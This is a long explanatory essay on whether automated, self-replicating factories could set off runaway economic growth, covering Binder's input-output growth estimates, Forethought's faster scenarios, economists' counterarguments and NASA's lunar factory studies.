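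Imas then gives a numerical example in which wages fall from 60% of national income to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, and output falls by nearly 48%. He thinks such a collapse is unlikely in reality, because wages would probably fall less and more slowly, governments would respond, and rich people would find new things to buy. Owners could also invest the money they didn't spend. But in his example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at its old level, which he considers unrealistic unless there were many more profitable projects to invest in. Factories that could build other factories might be such projects.

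Other economists are more confident that spending would hold up. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Tyler Cowen answers "No". He argues that producing more goods generates income for somebody, that prices fall until people can afford what the machines make, and that AI companies could not earn billions if nobody was buying. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), Fornaro and Wolf think AI may cause a slump because workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do, but they find that a central bank could turn the slump into a boom by lowering interest rates.

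Cowen may well be right that output would not collapse, but his reason is that people would still be buying. Some people who expect near-total automation go further and argue that only human wants could keep a fully automated economy running, because an AI tool with no aims of its own gains nothing by operating. On this view, governments might have to pay everyone an income to keep them buying, and any part of the economy that served only itself would collapse, much as a financial bubble does.

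One reply is that the economy doesn't need a mass of ordinary consumers. If a few owners receive all the income, the factories can make palaces and rockets for them instead of cars and houses for everyone else. Production would still depend on how much those owners want. Machines with their own aims would remove that dependence, but this argument relies again on Bostrom's assumption about the goal. Even without such machines, production might keep growing because the owners want to stay ahead of one another.

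### How much output could people use?

Even if production served only people, it could grow a good deal before they had enough. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Binder adds that this leaves out new goods that cheap production would make available, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

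Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly 12 months if it reinvested everything, and in 20 months if it reinvested half. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. The next table shows how long this and larger increases would take at both doubling times.

| Output compared with today | Doublings needed | Years at 12 months each | Years at 20 months each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
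| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 17 |

These times are somewhat too short. By Binder's account, people consume about four-fifths of what today's economy makes, and an economy that reinvests half its output would leave them a smaller share. To supply the same goods, it would have to grow to 16 times today's output instead of ten, which takes four doublings, or nearly seven years. It would also need time to get started, because today's factories mostly make the wrong things for rapid expansion. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, and thinks the wealthy American standard could reach everyone within a decade or so of full automation.

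The estimate is rough, but even a large error would change the result little. If people wanted ten times as much as Binder supposes, the economy would need only 3.3 more doublings to satisfy them. An economy that grew only to serve human wants would therefore stop fairly early, unless those wants grew as fast as output. For some goods they might, because people who want a bigger house than their neighbour's can never all be satisfied. Alexander imagines a future in which the super-rich, who already buy water from particular glaciers, order it from Pluto because they can't think of a better use for their money.

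### Why rivals might keep reinvesting

Countries and companies might keep building factories after their people had enough goods, because their rivals were doing the same. Binder gives an example in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a more technical account of his estimates. Two countries start with equal output, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvested everything. One does so, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4.

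Growth in this example compounds continuously, so after *t* years the first country's output has multiplied by e^(0.8t) and the second's by e^(0.4t), where e is about 2.718.

| Years | Reinvests everything | Reinvests half | First country's advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | equal |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 times |

After two years, the first country produces a little over twice as much as the second. If the first used this output to make weapons, the second might be at a military disadvantage because it had spent half of its own output on homes and hospitals. A country that feared this would have a reason to reinvest as much as its rival, and the rival would have the same reason not to slow down.

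The first country's people receive nothing during those two years, which no real government could manage for long. But if the country then began to spend half its output on its people, they would get more than twice as much as people in the second country. The same argument for waiting would apply again a year later. Binder finds that, without rivals, ordinary preferences for consuming now rather than later would roughly halve the growth rate, but he expects competition to push reinvestment higher.

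The fact that countries already compete yet still consume most of what they produce is weak evidence against Binder's argument. He points out that extra factories are of little use today because there are no workers to staff them. Machines that could build their own workforce would remove that reason for restraint.

Competition is a stronger motive for governments than for companies. A company that reinvests everything still depends on customers, because it is betting that someone will eventually buy its products. A government can use factories to make weapons without needing customers. If two rival governments each want more weapons than the other, no amount is enough for either. Critch similarly thinks his factory-factories may be more likely to appear among many competing organisations than under a single ruler, since competition favours whoever produces fastest.

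An agreement could remove the pressure if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Binder doubts it would last, because any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. The pressure also depends heavily on the growth rate. If neither country could grow by more than 3% a year, the one that reinvested half would be only about 3% behind after two years, and it could easily decide that the homes and hospitals were worth falling that far behind.

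## How fast could factories that build factories multiply?

How fast reinvested output can grow depends on how much machine time it takes to make another machine.

### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. A machine can either make 20 tons of steel a year or assemble new machines, which takes nine months each. A new machine contains 10 tons of steel, which a steelmaking machine produces in six months. One new machine therefore takes 15 months (1.25 years) of machine time, and each existing machine can produce 1/1.25 = 0.8 new ones a year on average. If a tenth of the machines wear out every year, the number of machines grows at a rate of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year.

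In general, let *a* be the steel a machine makes in a year, *b* the steel in one machine, *c* the years of machine time needed to assemble it, and *w* the share of machines that wear out each year. The growth rate is

g = 1/(b/a + c) − w.

If new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*, or about a year here.

The economy reaches this rate only if it divides its machines correctly. Out of every 1,000, 400 must make steel and 600 must assemble new machines. The 400 make 8,000 tons of steel a year, exactly enough for the 800 machines that the 600 can assemble. If 800 made steel instead, there would be enough steel for 1,600 new machines, but the other 200 could assemble only 267, and growth would fall to about 0.17 a year. The Von Neumann growth rate is the rate at the best possible mix, with all output reinvested.

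An input slows growth only in proportion to the machine time needed to produce it. If each machine needed twice as much steel, growth would fall from 0.7 to 0.47 per year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 12 months to about 18. If steel took no machine time to make, growth would rise only to 1.23 per year, because assembling the machines would still take time.

### Binder's calculation for 398 sectors

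In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the same rate for the whole US economy, divided into 398 sectors. He takes each sector's inputs from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed tables cover 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

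Binder needs three sets of numbers for each dollar of a sector's output. Matrix A lists the goods the sector uses up, such as the steel that goes into a car. B lists the equipment and buildings it must own. D lists how much of these it must replace each year. According to government figures, equipment depreciates by 10–20% a year and structures by 2–4%. He also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, which private companies rely on but don't own.

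If *x* lists the output of every sector, and people consume nothing, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

All output goes into making other goods, replacing what has worn out, or adding capacity. In the steel economy, where *s* is the yearly output of steel and *n* the yearly output of machines, the equation becomes a pair:

s = 10n

n = (g + 0.1)(s/20 + 0.75n)

Putting the first into the second gives 1 = 1.25(g + 0.1), so *g* is again 0.7. With 398 sectors, the arithmetic needs a computer. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one value of *g* goes with a mix in which every sector has positive output. Mathematicians call that value the Perron eigenvalue and the mix its eigenvector. This eigenvalue is also the fastest growth rate any mix can sustain, which makes it the Von Neumann growth rate.

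Growth depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. If robots cost nothing, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year at factories' present hours, 0.85 if they ran round the clock with normal stops for maintenance and cooling, and 1.38 if they ran every hour of the week without stopping. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rates. The table adds one cost at a time, and its last column covers only the two faster schedules.

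| Costs included so far | Present hours | Round the clock with stops | No stops | Doubling time in months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 6–10 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 7–11 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 7–12 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 9–14 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 15–26 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the growth rate because they pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and works almost without a break. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year, which covers its price in six weeks. He bases the cost of computing on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much processing matches a human brain, though the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. On the central figure, a $425,000 share of a data centre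 replaces about 130 workers. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate with round-the-clock running would drop from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the economy would still double in 18 months. Binder wrote in a later article for general readers that a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, which understates the drop he found.

The mining and fuel row assumes that extraction needs twice as much equipment as it does now. Oil and gas account for most of the lost growth, so giving up fossil fuels altogether would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

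Construction delays matter much more in a fast-growing economy than in today's. If every new machine in the steel economy started work six months late, growth would fall from 0.7 to 0.52, and with a two-year delay it would fall to 0.32. No delay would reduce growth to zero, because a late machine still makes more than one successor before it wears out. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders add materials throughout a project, the average wait is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years today, although Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days.

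Binder's finding that consumption would roughly halve growth comes from a standard formula for how fast people would choose to let the economy grow, (g − ρ)/η, where g is the Von Neumann rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, so if ρ is close to zero, people would choose a growth rate somewhere between half the Von Neumann rate and the full rate.

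### How far to trust the one-year figure

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser data with 45 sectors. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 on these data, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. He could not find reliable data for China, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

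The agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of American statistics, but it can't rule out an error common to all the tables. One possible source of error is that they average together products of very different difficulty. A sector for electronics includes both simple circuit boards and the most advanced chips. One reader objected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the real obstacle, since the industry is extremely complex and equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but he conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector. Even a small bottleneck could matter. In the steel economy, a part that takes up 1% of machine time barely affects the growth rate if its makers can expand along with everyone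 else, but it limits how fast the whole economy can grow if they can't.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth, like the steel economy with too few machines doing assembly. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to about 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. Binder modelled this change with 71 sectors, keeping consumption at its present level so that nobody would become poorer while the factories were being built.

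Machinery and metal production would double within months, because the US makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy production would take much longer to double, since it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment. Energy production is probably the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else uses energy. If factories ran round the clock, construction took no time and all output above present consumption went into growth, energy production would double in 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Even with a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first doubling would take less than seven years.

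The size of the initial investment matters little. In a simplified model, investors pay for a separate robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes, while the rest of the economy stays the same. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of national output each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years, because a sector that doubles roughly every year grows about 130-fold in that time. A runaway could therefore start as a small part of the economy, hardly show in total output for much of its growth, and still lag only several years behind a national programme.

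Binder considers all these rates conservative because they assume the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers and their wages. He then estimated rates for other methods, using only technology that exists or once existed. If construction is as fast as the best current practice, removing offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and other things that only human staff need raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. The rate reaches 1.28 if every plant also matches the best-managed ones, uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and relies more on robot labour than on specialised machinery.

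Cheap, short-lived equipment makes sense because a 30-year machine is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. By the end of its life, the economy would be a billion times larger and the machine would hardly count. (Nothing on Earth could grow a billionfold in this way, so the machine would probably outlast the boom.)

Some older production methods would be better than modern ones if robot workers were cheap. The US Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because industry has steadily replaced workers with equipment. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each ton of steel. Binder took 97 sectors whose products he could compare across the decades and let each use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a growth rate of 1.69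 to 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

These faster rates are much less certain than the one-year figure. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how much lighter engineers could make each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. He also did not recalculate the cost of mining for the new methods, which would use a different mix of materials.

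### Could the doubling time fall to weeks?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes even faster growth, in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, using cameras and microphones to advise them moment by moment. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, by bringing ordinary workers and firms closer to the productivity of the best and moving office workers into manual jobs. In the second stage, robot factories take over, and the number of robots doubles in about a year. In the third, very small machines build almost anything, and the doubling time shrinks to days or weeks.

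Forethought reaches the one-year figure in two ways. US manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its buildings and equipment are worth, so it could in principle double in two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less. The second method starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories that fast would be expensive, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, but cheaper mental labour brings it back to about a year. Binder's similar result is only weak confirmation, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

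The figure of days or weeks rests partly on experience curves, which track how much a product's cost falls each time total production doubles. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar used data from other industries because they had no trustworthy data on robots. They conclude that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

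Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. After 18 doublings, less than six years have passed, the number of robots is doubling every six days, and there are 262,144 times as many as at the start. If the first generation numbered ten million, there would be 2.6 trillion, or more than 300 for every person alive. If halving the doubling time took five doublings instead of three, reaching the same speed would require a billion times as many robots as at the start. Davidson and Hadshar say a quick calculation suggests that doubling times would fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room for robots. That conclusion depends on this pattern holding far beyond the range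 in which anyone has measured it, and on each robot needing little enough material.

Davidson and Hadshar also draw evidence from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that something with a brain can copy itself quickly. But a fruit fly eats fruit that a plant has already made, and it does not smelt metal, make chips or build the equipment for either. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny machines could multiply first and then switch to building complex ones, but nobody knows how to make such machines. They treat doubling in days or weeks as an upper limit on speed and call the whole note rough.

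Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a solar power system designed for rapid copying could double in weeks, but he thinks vehicles, robots and chips might take longer because their supply chains are complicated. The case for doubling in a year rests on a detailed calculation, but doubling in days depends on technology that nobody has built.

### Why most economists expect far less

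Most forecasters don't expect runaway growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected about 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave that scenario a 14% chance. Wachter and Wachter cite a lower estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 conclusion that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade.

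Binder replies that Acemoglu in effect froze AI at its 2023 abilities, and that most predictions of slow growth assume full automation won't happen. That may be a good assumption. Vasco Grilo, introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because an economist who doubts that full automation will happen can accept every number in Binder's table and still expect 2.5% growth.

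The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually forecast GDP, the total value of goods and services, while Binder measures physical output. If machines made goods almost free, people would spend most of their money on things that still took a person's time, such as babysitting or live singing. Economists call the rising relative price of such services cost disease. GDP might then grow slowly while factories doubled every year, but this would not reduce the amount of ore the factories used.

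Tasks that resist automation pose a more direct challenge. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that production is like a chain whose weak links would limit explosive growth. If software accounts for 2% of the economy and everything else stays the same, unlimited free software would make people only about 2% richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

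Results from their model vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which assumes that everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% a year by then, because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes.

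Binder replies that many of the weak links lie outside the factory system. For example, automating a mine or a steelworks doesn't require AI that can replace singers, babysitters or doctors. The calculation also doesn't need new research, because it relies only on copying existing machines. He accepts that companies would take time to adopt the technology, but thinks this would delay an explosion without preventing it.

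Land and minerals are harder to dismiss, because machines can't make more of them. After reviewing a range of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, since machines could then copy themselves. The standard way to add a fixed factor such as land is

Y = A K^(1−φ) N^φ,

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the number of machines, *N* is the fixed amount of land and φ is the share of income that goes to landowners. As machines multiply, each has less land to work with and produces less.

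In the steel economy, a land share of 5% would slow growth modestly, from 0.7 to 0.47 a year after ten doublings. With a share of 20%, growth would slow to 0.1 a year after ten doublings and stop after 15. How much growth slows therefore depends on how important the fixed factor is, and on whether machines can substitute for it as easily as the formula assumes.

Binder argues that minerals matter little because mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would hardly slow growth. The argument holds while miners can get more ore by using more equipment. It fails if they can't get the ore at any price, because a factory can't replace missing copper with extra steel unless engineers redesign its products. The weak-link argument applies here too, since losing an input that makes up 1% of the economy can stop everything that depends on it, even if making that input free would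 add little.

The supply of workers would also limit growth if some tasks still required people. Binder estimates that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, or about five years at 14 months each. If one task in 100 still needed people, production could grow 100-fold, which would take nearly eight years. Binder expects machines to be able to do the last tasks by then. If he is wrong, a shortage of workers would end the boom. The shortage could come sooner if those tasks needed years of training that most displaced workers didn't have.

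## How much of this can machines do today?

Binder's growth rates describe a whole economy, which already makes nearly every kind of machine it uses. A single factory makes only some of its own parts and buys the rest. Engineers call the share it can make itself its closure. A factory with 100% closure could copy itself from raw materials and energy alone, while one with 50% closure would need outside suppliers for half of every copy.

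### A factory for the Moon

NASA became interested in self-replicating factories because ordinary ones looked far too slow. In 1979, a NASA workshop considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery and about $1 billion. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years with a fixed amount of machinery, but less than 20 if the machinery could copy itself. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a speech that the technology was already available and that developing it might take a decade or so. The leaders of a NASA summer study in 1980 still avoided the subject until Frosch joined them in the third week and insisted that someone address it. Four participants, including Freitas, then formed their own team.

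*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the team's design. The factory begins as a 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, which robots take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, modelled on front loaders, dig a circular pit around the disc and carry the soil to chemical plants, which extract metals and other materials. One part of the factory casts and cuts these into components, and another assembles them into machines. A roof of solar cells supplies the power, and a computer at the centre runs everything. As the factory grows outward, the mining robots fill the old pit with waste so the pavers can extend the floor over it.

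The seed was supposed to make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one complete copy. The team chose one year as a trial value, then estimated that achieving it would take between 63 and 146 tons of machinery. Because the team assumed that speed rather than deriving it from the design, the study doesn't independently support Binder's similar doubling time.

The designers intended the growth to stop. In one layout, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making other products, so three generations produce a field of 40 factories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). Freitas and Gilbreath explain that planners would have to control the expansion to avoid running out of space and materials.

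The team also proposed a way to get there in four phases:

1. A robot arm assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy then has to do the same.
2. The arm also assembles other useful products.
3. The arm receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, so the system has to make its own parts, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
4. The system starts from ore and soil.

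NASA's new leadership chose not to fund any of this after Frosch left in 1981. His forecast proved too hopeful, and so did one by Raj Reddy, who headed the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995, Reddy listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the goals that would come within reach in 20 years. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials.

### The last few percent

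To find a factory's closure, an engineer can imagine taking it apart and ask whether the factory could make every piece. If it can't make a certain gear, the designers add a gear-cutting machine. That machine may contain other parts the factory can't make, which require more machines.

Suppose a design starts with 10,000 kinds of part, and making each kind adds an average of *r* new kinds. The complete list will contain

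10,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10,000/(1 − r)

kinds of part, as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.5, the list doubles to 20,000. If *r* is 0.9, it grows to 100,000, and if *r* is 1 or more, it never ends. *r* must be below 1 for industry as a whole, because factories between them make all the machines that factories use. Freitas and Gilbreath could not say how small a self-sufficient set of machines might be. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, treats near-complete closure as the most critical issue and concludes that designers would have to standardise parts to keep the list manageable.

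Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a plant could make 90–96% of what it needed on site. Those plants were meant to make particular products, not copies of themselves, so a self-replicating factory might do worse. Engineers named the parts a factory can't make for itself "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which people have to eat because their bodies can't make it. The usual examples are electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to manufacture.

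Microchips head the list because the equipment that makes them is far heavier than the chips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to one for a machine weighing several tons. A lunar factory might need only a few ounces of chips, but to make them it would have to build tons of equipment, plus whatever made the parts for that equipment. Importing the chips would be far easier. With 96% closure, a rocket would carry only a twenty-fifth of the load needed if everything came from Earth.

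The last few percent is also a problem for raw materials. Freitas and Gilbreath used three lists of elements to calculate how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every element in a copy of itself.

| Materials in the factory | Elements | Soil per kilogram of factory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same mix as US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Simplified mix of US non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
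| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the material. Nearly all the remaining digging would be for small amounts of rare elements. A 100-ton copy with the full American mix would take about 300,000 tons of soil, compared with 4,500 tons for the lunar design. This soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, roughly 350 times less than 0.5% copper ore. A factory on Earth would therefore start with much richer rock, but its designers would have the same reason to avoid rare elements once the good deposits were gone.

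Automated factories with incomplete closure can still multiply exponentially as long as someone supplies the missing "vitamin" parts. A 100-ton factory with 96% closure needs four tons of these parts for each copy. Starting from one factory and doubling every year, the tenth doubling would need about 2,000 tons, a small cargo in world trade. Human-run chip plants could thus support a rapidly growing robot sector for some years. Later, the sector could grow no faster than its suppliers, and they could halt its growth by refusing to sell.

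*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes using partial closure deliberately. Its plan would land as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the machines at first, and the industry would make more and more of its own parts until it needed no supplies from Earth. By then it would have between 156 and 40,000 tons of equipment, depending on the assumptions. That wide range reflects how uncertain the growth rate of such a system is.

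Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal, timber and rubber from his own mines, forests and plantations and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars. But people did the work, and building another River Rouge took far more than a car factory's output.

### Robots in factories and shops

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The total grew by 9%, a rate that would double it in about eight years. The IFR expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, an increase of less than 8% a year. The number of robots is growing steadily, but much more slowly than it would in an industrial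 explosion.

Growth is much faster in one part of Chinese industry that matters for self-replication. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that metal and machinery companies installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44% from the year before. These companies make machines, including some for other factories. But one year's increase doesn't establish a trend, and the figure doesn't show how many of the robots help to make robots.

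The number of humanoid robots is growing faster, from a far smaller base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). These numbers are uncertain, as estimates for the first half of the year range from 19,100 worldwide, in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), to more than 40,000 from China alone, in Liao (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

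Few humanoid robots work in factories. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (Yang, 2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. More than 60% went into entertainment, education, research and collecting training data, and about 19% guided visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing took 13%, or roughly 2,900 robots, equal to about 1% of the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories install in six months. The Chinese company AgiBot does have groups of humanoids on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and a two-armed robot on wheels from its rival Galbot passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March. DIGITIMES attributes most of the latest growth to shops, theme parks and other public places.

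Price probably isn't what keeps humanoid robots out of factories. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized humanoid for $20,000, both below the $30,000 he used to estimate how quickly a robot would pay for itself. He thinks mechanical ability isn't the obstacle either. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled manipulators for skilled jobs such as handling radioactive material since the late 1940s. Robots lacked a controller that could see and think. AI now lets them fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Remote-controlled arms show that machines can do skilled work under good control, but fitting a bearing or repairing a furnace is much harder than folding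 laundry.

A factory also needs managing. The NASA team estimated that its lunar factory would need 272 billion bits of memory, about 34 gigabytes, which now fits on an ordinary phone. Storing the instructions is now trivial, but writing them is not, and neither is coping when something goes wrong. Binder, who expects AI to transform industry, wrote in August 2026 that watching the AI model Claude run a small store was "a bit like watching a child running a lemonade stand". He also wrote in that article that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Skill with software evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about stock and suppliers, and a shop is much simpler than a steelworks. Older models showed similar weaknesses in the simulated vending-machine business described earlier. The models are improving quickly, so neither example is a safe guide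 to what they will manage in a few years.

### Machines that make machines without humanoids

The number of humanoid robots may be a poor measure of progress towards a self-replicating factory. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* (2025) that humanoids are too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production. Factories already do most of their work with simpler machines, many of which repeat a single motion. Humanoids would mainly take the jobs still left to people, in buildings designed for people.

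Drexler gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make the whole product, or the product could pass along a line of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If the robots and devices work at the same speed, the two arrangements produce the same amount. But Drexler supposes that a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. The line then costs as much as ten robots and produces as much as 10,000, which is 1,000 times the output per dollar.

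But somebody must design those 1,000 devices, make their parts and put them together. Drexler expects AI to do the designing, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the parts. He regards AI design as more important than AI control of robots. As an early example, he quotes a BBC report about a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have sold for about $40,000 because of its expensive arm. The company says using AI in engineering and manufacturing cut the cost to $1,000.

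Drexler's numbers are illustrative, and robots have since become cheaper. To show how expensive humanoids can be, he cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, several times the price of a complete Unitree G1 today. The G1's hand may be far less capable, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison, because a simple device that only pushes or turns something will nearly always be cheaper than a machine that can walk.

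One part of Drexler's argument is weaker when applied to runaway growth. He says that assembling unique parts into specialised machinery is among the hardest tasks to automate but also among the least important, because it happens rarely. That is true of a factory that makes the same product for ten years. In an economy that doubles every year, companies would have to build as much production machinery each year as already existed, so assembling it would be one of their main jobs. Drexler partly allows for this in a note, saying that very rapid expansion would make it practical to mass-produce the production machines too, with human labour where necessary.

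Specialised machines might also make closure harder. A thousand different devices could have many more kinds of part than a thousand identical robots. The NASA team's arithmetic suggests that this would be manageable if the same few machine tools could make nearly all of those parts, because each new device would then add little to the list of machines required. If every device needed its own special tools, the list might keep growing without end.

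On Drexler's account, a runaway could begin without large numbers of humanoid robots. Better warning signs would be AI that can design complete production lines and a rapid increase in the machine tools that make parts for them. Binder says those tools are already in short supply.

### From ore to a finished factory

The production chain begins at the mine, and some large open-pit mines use driverless trucks and drills. People still maintain and supervise the equipment and handle unexpected problems. Steelworks and chemical plants have used computers to control their processes for decades, because material flows through them continuously and the same operations repeat.

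Machines can also cut metal parts with no one present. Freitas and Merkle collected examples, as of 2004, of "lights-out" factories, named for machines that don't need lighting. At a toolmaker in Leicester, England, an operator set up two machines at 6 p.m., checked them at 9 and left them running until 7 the next morning. Haas Automation, a large American maker of computer-controlled machine tools, ran its machine shop almost unattended on the second shift, but assembled the finished tools on a single shift. IBM had a keyboard factory in Texas where no one touched the product, although engineers stayed on site to tend the machines and drivers brought the materials.

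Chip plants were among the most automated factories, since manufacturers wanted to reduce contamination and get more use out of their equipment. Chips, the hardest vitamin part to make, therefore come from plants that need few people to handle the product. They remain on the list of vitamin parts because the plants are difficult to build.

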